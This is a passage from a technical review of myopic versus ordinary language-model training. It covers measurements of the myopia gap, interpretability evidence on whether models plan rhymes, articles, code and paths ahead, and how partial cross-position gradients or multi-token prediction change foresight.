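Wu and colleagues then tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each size in both ways on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap in loss increased with size, and results on standard language tests showed a similar pattern. They plotted the losses without listing the values. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. The increase with size agrees with the informal runs at Conjecture that *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes.

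Wu and colleagues started every run from an ordinarily pretrained checkpoint, because ten million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch. The ordinary version then continued with the same kind of training. The myopic version started with whatever circuits pretraining had built across positions, but its training no longer rewarded the part of each circuit at the earlier position. Some of the difference between the two versions may therefore come from the switch in training, and would not appear if the myopic model had been trained that way from the beginning. Larger models presumably have more such circuits to replace, so the effect of switching could also increase with size and produce some of the observed trend.

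Starting from a pretrained model could also make the gap look too small. Myopic training removes the reward for preparing for later tokens but doesn't penalise doing so. If a preparatory feature takes up capacity that the present prediction hardly needs, training puts little pressure on the network to remove it, and the supposedly myopic model will keep benefiting from preparation it learned in pretraining. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the switching cost, so even the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

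The training settings also varied with model size, but were the same for both kinds of training at each size. The smallest model took about 20,000 updates with batches of 512 sequences, while the largest took about 156,000 with batches of 64 and a fifth of the learning rate. If adapting to myopic training depends on the number or size of the updates, some models had more opportunity to adapt than others.

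Wu and colleagues avoided retraining by using checkpoints that the developers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model saved during pretraining. They compared the part of the gradient that serves the present prediction with the part that serves later ones, and found that the part for the present was larger throughout. They infer that it dominates training, but the sizes are a poor measure of how much computation serves later tokens. At a minimum of the total loss, the whole gradient is zero, so its two parts are equal and opposite whatever the network computes.

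### Later measurements

Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison on simple children's stories, using four-layer networks and 64-token texts. Across ten random seeds, the ordinary models averaged a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap for GPT-2, even though the networks are much smaller, which seems to contradict the finding that the gap increases with size.

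Much of the discrepancy may come from where each study cuts the gradient. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping it after computing the keys and values of earlier positions, whereas the 2024 experiments detached the hidden states before that step. With the later cut, the loss at a position can't train W_K and W_V to extract useful information from earlier states. Those matrices learn only from each position's attention to itself. This removes the training signal for pre-caching and also weakens the network's ability to learn to use breadcrumbs, so we would expect a larger gap.

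| | GPT-2 (Wu and colleagues) | Four-layer models (Rofin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | search passages | children's stories |
| Where the gradient stops | at earlier hidden states | at earlier keys and values |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The text and the length of training also differ, and nobody has run both versions of the cut on the same model. The two gaps therefore can't yet be compared directly, and the larger one doesn't show that small models depend heavily on pre-caching.

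In the same experiments, Rofin and colleagues probed the hidden states for parts of speech and grammatical relations, and found them about equally well in both kinds of model. Knowing that a word is a verb helps predict the next word, so a network will learn it without any signal from later losses. The exception was how far into the original story an excerpt came from. In the ordinary models, the signal from later losses began to contribute to this feature only partway through training, so short training runs could miss some pre-caching.

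These probes concern single features, and one can also ask which part of the gradient produced each feature. To find out, Rofin and colleagues train a network twice along an identical path. From the first run, they get the direction that represents the feature in the hidden state at the end of training. In the second, they calculate at every step how far each part of the gradient moves the network towards that final representation.

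They applied the method to a six-layer transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The network is given only the list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next, yet it learns to represent the state of the board. On some squares, flipping the disc would leave the legal next moves unchanged. For these squares, the direct signal from the next prediction made no detectable contribution (a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74, in the method's own units). The signal from later losses contributed between 0.55 and 3.05. Circuit sharing, in which a network computes something at one position because the same weights are useful at others, contributed between 2.93 and 9.91.

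So most of the network's information about the irrelevant squares probably came from reuse of the same weights, and a smaller part from training that served later predictions. Myopic training leaves circuit sharing intact, so the myopia gap doesn't count computation that arises through sharing and is useful only for later tokens. Much more of a model's computation can therefore serve later tokens than training put there for that purpose. The Othello figures come from a single training run and cover a sample of squares and positions.

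For a model too large to retrain, Rofin and colleagues used a cruder method. They took features from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and removed one feature at a time at a token where it was strongly active. They then compared the change in the prediction of the next token with the changes in the predictions after it:

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

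A feature with a high Q acts mostly on later tokens. Among nearly 14,600 features, those related to code or to the formal structure of text were more likely to have a very high or very low Q. Strengthening high-Q features also made the model write more code and punctuation. This fits with multiplication, where later steps needed work the model had already done.

When Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, the map relied less on features with high Q than on features that act immediately. They take this as strong evidence that the readable traces of later words are breadcrumbs. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because Q describes what a feature does in the finished model and doesn't show whether the feature came from training on later losses or from circuit sharing.

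Monea and colleagues trained models of up to 1.678 billion parameters from scratch, then tested how much they rely on old states by blocking access to those more than 64 tokens back. They measured how much worse predictions became at positions up to 2,048 tokens into a document. Predictions worsened 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the design that separates prediction from preparation as in a control where one slot does both. Later positions evidently make more use of a slot when training leaves it freer to prepare. But blocking old states removes breadcrumbs along with prepared material, so this measurement isn't a myopia gap either.

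No one has published a measurement of the myopia gap in a model near the scale of the most capable current ones. The largest model in these comparisons is the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and its myopic training was limited to fine-tuning. Training a frontier model a second time without the cross-position gradient would be very expensive and would produce a worse model.

There is some indirect evidence from larger systems. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition math problems without writing out any reasoning. When the prompt included irrelevant filler before the answer, such as a string of counting numbers, accuracy rose from 45% to 51%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. Language models released before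 2024 had not benefited from filler in earlier tests.

The filler contains nothing about the problem, so the gain presumably comes from computation that the model does while reading the filler and uses when it answers. The ordinary GPT-2 did something similar with padded zeros, but here there is no myopically trained model for comparison. Weights that learned to solve problems where the answer comes next might also run at the filler positions, and the later phases of a commercial model's training could have taught it to use those positions. The result therefore indicates that a recent large model can use filler positions to help compute a later token, but it doesn't show how much of that ability a myopically trained model would have.

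## Whether planning ahead needs a non-myopic training signal

A language model that chooses the last word of a line of verse before writing the rest is not cognitively myopic, but it may still be prediction-myopic. Poets choose the early words of a line so that it can end on the rhyme, so a model that guesses the ending will predict the early words better. The loss at each of those words rewards the guess, and would still reward it if developers removed the cross-position gradient. Ordinary training, which keeps that gradient, can also reward a model for working out the ending before it helps predict the next word, so that the model can use it for later words.

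Researchers call both of these planning, and evidence that a model plans doesn't show which kind it is doing. The difference matters for enforcement because myopic training should not remove a plan that improves the next prediction.

Guesses about distant text can help a model predict the very next token. In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) added a separate planner that predicts a rough plan for many sentences ahead. When they gave a language model several sampled plans, it predicted the next token more accurately. But they built the planner to look ahead, so we can't infer from their result whether next-token loss alone would produce one.

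### What probes, interventions and information measures can show

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is only forward planning, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

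A plan that shapes the words before its target also helps to predict those words, so the cases that best satisfy this definition are often the easiest to explain by next-token loss. The early representation of Austin fails the definition but is a better candidate for pre-caching, because it doesn't help to predict the word "is".

Researchers have looked for plans in three ways. The oldest uses probes to predict something about later text from a hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, although the task requires no planning.

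*Future Lens* (Koyena Pal and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this kind. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), it trained a probe that could recover likely tokens four places ahead from a single hidden state, though only at some layers. This made the question measurable, but a myopic model could pass the same test by computing breadcrumbs, which are features that help predict the next token and also happen to be useful for later ones.

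Researchers can change a hidden state and record what happens to the output. They can add a vector to the state (steering), replace it with the state from another prompt (patching), or remove a feature from it. If the later text changes in the expected way, the network can use information at that place, but it may not normally do so. Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?* that a representation might have an effect only when researchers insert it artificially.

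Information measures estimate how far ahead the dependence reaches. The usual quantity is mutual information, which for two variables A and B is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if knowing one variable reveals nothing about the other. If A summarises the states before the model starts writing and B the state from which it chooses its tenth word, a high value means that the two vary together. This alone doesn't establish that the early computation caused the later choice.

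All three methods examine a trained network, and different training signals could have produced the same network. To infer anything about the signal, researchers have to check whether the plan helps the prediction at the position where the model computes the plan.

### Plans that help with the next token

Qwen-3 models can plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave them sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and traced which internal features led to the article. At the word "is", they found features for "accountant" that raised the probability of "an". When they removed these features, models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse. When they multiplied the features by five in examples that a model had got wrong, it chose "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model can get "a" right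 from how common it is.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the accountant feature just happens to resemble the output direction for "an" and involves no reasoning about grammar. When they boosted the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, the benefit mostly disappeared, so the effect must run largely through intermediate features that select the article.

A perfectly prediction-myopic model should show all of this, since the features are at the position that predicts the article. The same applies to another of their tasks, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must compute the upcoming answer, 1, to write "is" rather than "are".

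On that second task, Qwen-3 models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer, yet they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They failed even though next-token loss directly rewards foreseeing the number here, so a failure to plan is poor evidence that a model's training was myopic. Larger models plan more, but for the same reason this doesn't imply that planning needs a signal from later losses. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is resource-intensive to implement, and that models learn it after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss.

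Code provides less obvious cases of planning. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python problems that its instruction-tuned version solves. They used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features that are easier to interpret. They count a feature as a plan if it points towards a later token (the target) and if subtracting it has three effects: it changes the token the model is about to write, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the output. If a feature matters only immediately before its target, they call the behaviour improvisation.

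The instruction-tuned model planned on 13 problems and improvised on 11. The other 36 fell into neither group and included ambiguous cases that Nainani and colleagues set aside, such as those where the intervention produced nonsense or the target already appeared in the prompt. The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The base version sometimes planned towards the wrong token, so Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves plans that pretraining has already produced. That conclusion is plausible for their examples, but the planning problems may simply have been harder.

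The method counts a feature as a plan only if it changes the token the model is about to write, so it would miss a plan that the model had stored but not begun to use. A myopic model could have such a feature at the position that makes the prediction, because the feature helps choose the next token. In one problem, for example, the program has to form the largest number from a list of digits. Just before the model writes "digits", a feature at that position points towards "sort". Suppressing the feature makes the model write "max" instead of "digits", and the program fails.

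In another problem, a feature computed at the word "sorted" points towards the "1" that will select the second element of each pair. It influences the comma three tokens later, while the next token is an opening bracket. This looks more like preparation, but the feature is in the first layer, where the network has had little chance to use context, so it may reflect only an association between "sorted" and the code that usually follows.

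I doubt that a third example is a plan for the task. The problem is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 back to the word "find" in the prompt. In the wording these prompts share, "find" comes directly after "Write a function to", before any mention of tetrahedral numbers, so the causal mask keeps the hidden state at "find" from containing anything about them. Suppressing a feature there did push the model towards a wrong program, but this can't have removed a plan made for this problem.

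### Rhyming couplets

Rhyme allows a longer gap between a plan and its target. The standard example is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Suppose that a model has written "His hunger was" and expects the line to end in "rabbit" with a probability of 0.7 and in "habit" with a probability of 0.3. It can then predict the next word by averaging over the endings:

p(next word) = Σ p(ending) × p(next word | ending)

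In an example with invented numbers, the line's ending is "rabbit" with probability 0.7 and "habit" with probability 0.3. If "like" comes next half the time when the ending is "rabbit" and 5% of the time when it is "habit", its probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.37. A model that ignored the rhyme might give "like" its ordinary frequency after those words, say 0.1. If 0.37 is right, using it instead of 0.1 lowers the expected loss at that word by about 0.25 nats. This calculation therefore helps a prediction-myopic model predict the word after "was".

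A myopic model has less reason to work out how the line will end at the line break, where it has to predict "His". If both endings make "His" equally likely, guessing the ending doesn't help with that prediction. An ordinary model might still work out the endings at the break, because every later position in the line can then use the result instead of repeating the work. The two models could write identical poems, so to tell them apart we need to know at which position the plan forms and whether it helps predict the next word.

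In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme at the line break, before starting the second line. They traced the influence of interpretable features through the network and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at that point. Without intervention, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also steered the model toward a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems, and the line ended in that word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, steering toward "green" worked only when applied at the line break.

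The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which is strong evidence that the model plans in both directions but weaker evidence about the training signal. In the carrot couplet, both versions begin "His hunger was", so the plan made no visible difference until the fourth word, as we would expect if the model had stored the ending for later. In another poem, however, injecting "green" changed the first word of the line from "Illuminating" to "Upon". A plan that can change the next word may have formed because it helps predict that word. Even where the first word stays the same, the plan may have changed its probability.

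Haiku, a commercial model, also went through further training after pretraining. Rewards for complete answers could have encouraged it to plan, whatever it had learned from next-token loss. Hanna and Ameisen expect training on a model's own output to increase the pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from the tokens it chose earlier.

Attempts to find the same behaviour in open models have had mixed results. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features met their criteria for planning. The features that pointed to "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion combined, so the researchers call this improvisation.

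Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, instead call implicit planning universal. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model from one sound to another, they take its average hidden state at the end of lines with each sound and compute

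steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new sound − average for the old sound)

They add this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. In most models, steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended with the original one.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every" planning to end on "trick", the line should still suggest "trick" without the first line to set up the rhyme. All 23 models recovered the right rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered toward a different rhyme suggested the new sound about as strongly as ordinary lines suggested the original one.

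The chance level comes from how often a model produces the other rhyme sounds, which may not fully rule out a simpler explanation. First lines that end in "-ight" are probably more often about light and night, so a second line on the same subject could lead to "night" without any planning for the rhyme. The steering vectors come from averages over the same lines, so they may partly reflect the subject as well as the sound.

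Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with Qwen-3 models writing couplets. They steered the models by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models hardly adapted the words before the rhyme to fit it. A steered model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the words it had written under steering. They conclude that the models plan forward but mostly not backward.

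The two tests differ in how easily they detect a small adaptation. Hanna and Ameisen let the model see the first line, so it can find a rhyme whatever the second line suggests. Maar and colleagues delete the first line, so the second is the only clue. Weak backward planning could therefore appear in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. Gemma-2-2B's failure also conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because Nainani and colleagues require a feature for a particular word, and a model can favour a sound before it has chosen a word.

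A similar difference explains a disagreement about "a" and "an". The smallest Qwen-3 models always choose "a", so they fail Hanna and Ameisen's test. Maar and colleagues used 500 questions about nouns that take different articles, and steered models at the question mark from one noun to the other. In all 23 models, the proportions of "a" and "an" shifted toward the new noun's article. Steering can strengthen a connection that is normally too weak to change the model's choice. "Planning starts at one billion parameters" and "planning succeeds at 14 billion" may therefore describe the same gradual change, and a prediction-myopic model could show either result.

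### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, but it may not change a plan. The last word also determines which sound the model has to match, so altering its hidden state may just make the model treat "brick" as though it rhymed with "rain". A model that looked back at "brick" whenever it needed the rhyme, without planning ahead, would respond to the steering in the same way.

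Ma and Rui tried to separate the two by comparing the last word with the line break. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model of each of three families, the hidden state at the line break contained much more information about the coming rhyme than the states just after it. They then patched each position, replacing its hidden state with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at that position. Each figure is based on 100 completions.

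| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect of patching moves from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads carry most of the information across, and patching that route alone achieved about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. All the patching results come from five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast between the models is large and also appeared in a steering experiment with more prompts.

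Maar and colleagues likewise found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. So size can't be the whole explanation, because a 9-billion-parameter model stores a usable rhyme there and a 70-billion-parameter one apparently doesn't. Qwen and Llama combine the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma separates them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models do too and show no such effect. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

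A myopic explanation is enough for most of these models, which seem to look back at the rhyme word when they need it for a prediction. Hanna and Ameisen describe features in Qwen-3 that become active partway through the second line and mark its approaching end. These features direct attention to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the rhyme sound. Each step helps the model predict the next word. In some cases, the largest models also foresee a short phrase, such as "in the night", where guessing "night" helps them write "in".

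The unused rhyme information at the line break in Qwen and Llama is harder to interpret. If no later position uses it, training can't have put it there for later use. Ma and Rui suggest that it may accumulate passively because the break attends strongly to the word before it. Circuit sharing would also explain it, if the heads that retrieve a rhyme later in the line also run at the break. But patching can miss information that a model uses only as a backup, so the model may still make some use of it.

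Gemma is the best candidate for planning that depends on later losses. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that read from the last word and the line break throughout the second line. The heads affect the output only at certain points, usually towards the end. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the unsteered and steered models both began the next line with "And stood for years, enduring", but the unsteered model then favoured "every trick" and the steered one "sun and rain". Copying the steered activity of just these two heads into the unsteered model recovered 89% of the difference at that point, and between 59% and 93% across four couplets.

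The stored rhyme may also affect the first word of the second line, so these results don't establish that the model stores it at the break because words near the end of the line will need it. Maar and colleagues chose four couplets in which the two versions diverged around the middle of the line, so these examples can't show how often the first word is affected. Ma and Rui couldn't measure that effect because their patching prompts already supply the opening words of the second line.

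Even if the rhyme at the line break didn't help predict the first word, a myopic model could still represent it there through circuit sharing, and later positions could learn to use it as a breadcrumb. The Gemma result is stronger evidence of preparation for later tokens than the Qwen and Llama results, but it isn't conclusive.

### Paragraphs and paths

Longer plans raise the same problem. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to read Llama-3.2-3B's next paragraph from its hidden states at the break before it. One method copies those states into a fresh run of the model with no other context and lets it continue writing. Another trains a linear map from the states to a text embedding, which a separate decoder turns into text. They scored the results by their similarity to the paragraph the model had written.

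| What the prediction is based on | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 |
| States copied into a fresh run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the states | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

The break thus contains roughly as much information about the coming paragraph as the paragraph's first five tokens do, mostly about its general subject. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, with less success. They show that the information is present but don't test whether the model uses the decoded details to write the paragraph.

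Even a myopic model would need some information about the next paragraph's topic when it starts that paragraph, because the first word depends on the topic. Pochinkov and colleagues found that the topic appears at about that point. In Gemma-2-9B, the text they decoded just before a paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the next topic, which rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They therefore call the model relatively myopic. Their method may underestimate earlier plans, though, because a model that continues from a state copied mid-paragraph will probably finish that paragraph first, even if the state also contains the next topic.

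Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how the planning horizon varies with the task in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small GPT-style models, compressed groups of hidden states into short codes, and estimated the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for later decisions. On an artificial language with mostly local rules, this mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On a path-finding task, it stayed high for later steps.

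In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the connections of a random graph in scrambled order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. Suppose the correct path is 1, 17, 13, 2. The states before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate node, here 13, than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

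A prediction-myopic model should do that too. To choose 17 over the other neighbours of node 1, it has to compute that 17 leads to the goal, and the easiest way may be to compute the later node, 13, first. Computing 13 is then a step in predicting 17. Shared information between the prompt's states and the later decisions is also unsurprising, because the graph in the prompt determines which answers are correct.

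The same models retained information about correct paths they didn't use. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built each graph with two correct paths and one decoy that shared no nodes with them. On the short paths, the prompt's states carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. Next-token loss can explain this as well. If training answers may follow either correct path, the best prediction of the first step splits its probability between the two.

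Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared next-token training with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several coming tokens at once.

| | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths: information ratio | 7.60 | 6.29 |
| Short paths: accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Long paths: information ratio | 1.45 | 1.82 |
| Long paths: accuracy | 60% | 85% |

The ratio compares the unused correct path with the decoy. Multi-token training helped on long paths but not on short ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say in their introduction that multi-token training modestly reduces myopic behaviour, but in their conclusion they say there are no consistent differences between the two methods. These figures fit the conclusion better.

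Neither result shows whether planning ahead needs a non-myopic training signal. The model with next-token training also received the cross-position gradient, since nothing in the set-up blocked it. Both training signals in the experiment were therefore non-myopic, and there was no myopic model to compare them with.

### The missing test

Researchers could test this directly by looking for the same plans in a myopically trained model. They would train two identical networks on the same text, one of them without the cross-position gradient, as Wu and colleagues did to measure the myopia gap. After checking that both networks can rhyme and choose articles, the researchers would apply the same probes and interventions to each.

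If the myopic network still anticipates "accountant" when it writes "an", that would confirm that this kind of planning needs no signal from later losses. I expect that result, but what happens at the line break is harder to predict. If the myopic network rhymes equally well but looks back at the rhyme word each time, the stored plan in the ordinary network probably came from later losses. If the myopic network also stores the rhyme at the break, either the rhyme helps predict the next line's first word or circuit sharing is enough to put it there.

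None of the planning studies described here trained such a network. The closest comparison is by Rofin and colleagues, who probed small myopic and ordinary models for grammatical features but didn't look for planned words.

The main obstacle to testing this is scale. So far, researchers have found a usable rhyme at the line break only in Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, and in Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The largest myopic model that Wu and colleagues tested had only 2.8 billion. A plan found in that model could also be left over from its ordinary pretraining, so the test needs a network trained myopically from the start. Such a network will predict somewhat worse overall, so if it fails to plan, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary network of similar ability before attributing the failure to the missing training signal.

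A small artificial language could avoid much of this cost. A program would choose the last word of each line first and then write the rest to fit. In one version of the language, the ending would influence the first word of the line, and in another it would influence only the fourth. An ordinary network might store the ending at the line break in both versions. Myopic training would directly encourage this only in the first version. If a myopic network also did it in the second, the likely cause would be circuit sharing.

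## Training a model to look less far or further ahead

Myopic training removes the cross-position gradient and ordinary training keeps all of it, but developers could also keep only part of it. To make a model look further ahead, they can train it to predict several tokens at once or reward whole completions. These methods affect different kinds of myopia, so a model can become less myopic in one sense but not in another.

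### Scaling the signal from later losses

The natural way to train something in between is to multiply the cross-position gradient by a number λ from 0 to 1. As before, ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ is the copy of the parameters at position i. The update then follows

g(λ) = Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, where j runs over the positions after i

Setting λ = 0 gives myopic training, and λ = 1 gives ordinary training. Wu and colleagues compared only these two settings, so their results don't show whether the myopia gap shrinks steadily as λ rises or mostly disappears at some small value of λ.

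A model trained with a small λ might still do a lot of preparation. If a feature raises the present loss by c and lowers later losses by s, training favours it when λs is greater than c. In the earlier coin-flip example where the second target always equals b, passing on b instead of a raises the first loss by 0.37 and lowers the second by 0.69, so the network switches from a to b at a λ of about 0.53. A real network has many features with different thresholds, which could make the overall change look gradual. But where a position has spare capacity, preparation doesn't raise the present loss, so any λ above zero favours it. Lowering λ would first remove the features that raise the present loss most relative to their later benefit, and would remove those that don't raise it last. Since preparation seems to raise GPT-2's present loss by only about 0.02 per token, most of it may need little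 or no sacrifice, and a model trained at λ = 0.1 could end up much closer to the ordinary model than to the myopic one.

Common optimisers would add to this effect. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If a parameter's gradient comes only from later losses, multiplying that gradient by 0.1 shrinks the divisor too, so the update hardly changes.

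In myopic attention, each position reads detached copies of earlier hidden states. An intermediate version could read the blend λh + (1 − λ)h̃, where h is the hidden state and h̃ its detached copy. This leaves the output unchanged but scales the gradient passing back through the blend by λ. The scaling applies each time a route crosses between positions, so a route straight from position 3 to position 1 gets weight λ, while a route through position 2 gets λ². To weight all routes between positions equally, the program can compute the myopic gradient g(0) and the ordinary gradient g(1) separately and use the weighted average (1 − λ)g(0) + λg(1), though this takes more computation.

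λ treats every later position alike. A discount factor would instead reduce the weight with distance, and a cutoff would keep full weight up to a limit and none beyond it.

| Setting | Weight on the loss 1 position later | 10 positions later | 100 positions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Cutoff after 10 positions | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model trained with the cutoff would get the same reward as an ordinary model for preparing for the end of a sentence, but no direct reward for preparing for the next page. A model trained with λ = 0.5 would get half the ordinary reward for both. Calling either model "half myopic" would hide this difference.

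### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction asks for more foresight than ordinary training does. In the version by Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, a shared stack of layers computes the hidden state, and n separate output heads each predict one of the next n tokens from it:

Lₙ = −Σₜ Σₖ log p(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ), where k runs from 1 to n

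With n = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. With n = 2, a model that has read "The animal in the cage is" must predict the article with one head and the noun with the other, without seeing the article. It has to represent "orangutan" at the word "is" even in a language where the article doesn't depend on the noun. The objective therefore directly discourages cognitive myopia. Training still adjusts the first head only for the next token. After training, developers can discard the other heads and generate text as usual.

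This setting is independent of λ. Gradients from the extra losses reach the hidden state at their own position through the heads, without passing through any later position. A developer could block the cross-position gradient entirely, set n = 4, and still get hidden states that anticipate the next four tokens.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) provides part of the motivation for such objectives by presenting a task on which training fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor. Critics of language models often make a different argument, that errors compound. For example, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan set this argument aside because it assumes that training has already produced an accurate next-token predictor.

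In Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, d paths lead out from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. The easy method is to trace the path back from the goal, because there is only one way to go at each step. Ordinary training interferes with learning this method because it shows the model the correct earlier nodes as it predicts each next one. Once the model has seen the first node of the path, it can find each later node by looking up the previous node's connection in the list. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

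The cheat works for every node except the first, and learning the first node from its own loss alone is very hard. The model must combine several lookups in the right order, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and getting only some of the steps right doesn't lower the loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model (a different kind of sequence model) on 200,000 of these graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, the rate expected from guessing the first node. When given a random first node, they nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. During generation, unlike in training, nothing corrects a wrong first node.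 *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

This is puzzling if the training signal explains a model's foresight. The loss on the first node rewards looking ahead, even in a prediction-myopic model, and ordinary training leaves the cross-position gradient intact. But once the model predicts the later nodes almost perfectly by looking them up, their losses are close to zero, and almost no signal travels back from them. Raising λ above 1 would only multiply that tiny signal.

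Two changes to the task support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answer, so that the model wrote the path from goal to start, performance rose sharply, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. They also replaced the true answer in the model's input with a meaningless repeated token, which forced the model to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. On most graphs, models trained this way couldn't fit even the training data. But on some of the easier ones they learned the task and solved new examples, and in the case plotted step by step they learned the later nodes first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats these successes as further evidence against the usual training method, but notes that the remedy did not work consistently.

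Gloeckle and colleagues tested multi-token prediction on a much larger scale. They trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code, and removed one shared layer for each extra head to keep the comparison fair. The small models did worse with multi-token prediction, but the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems with it on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of programming problems. They also varied n for models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

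| Tokens predicted at once | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS (introductory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

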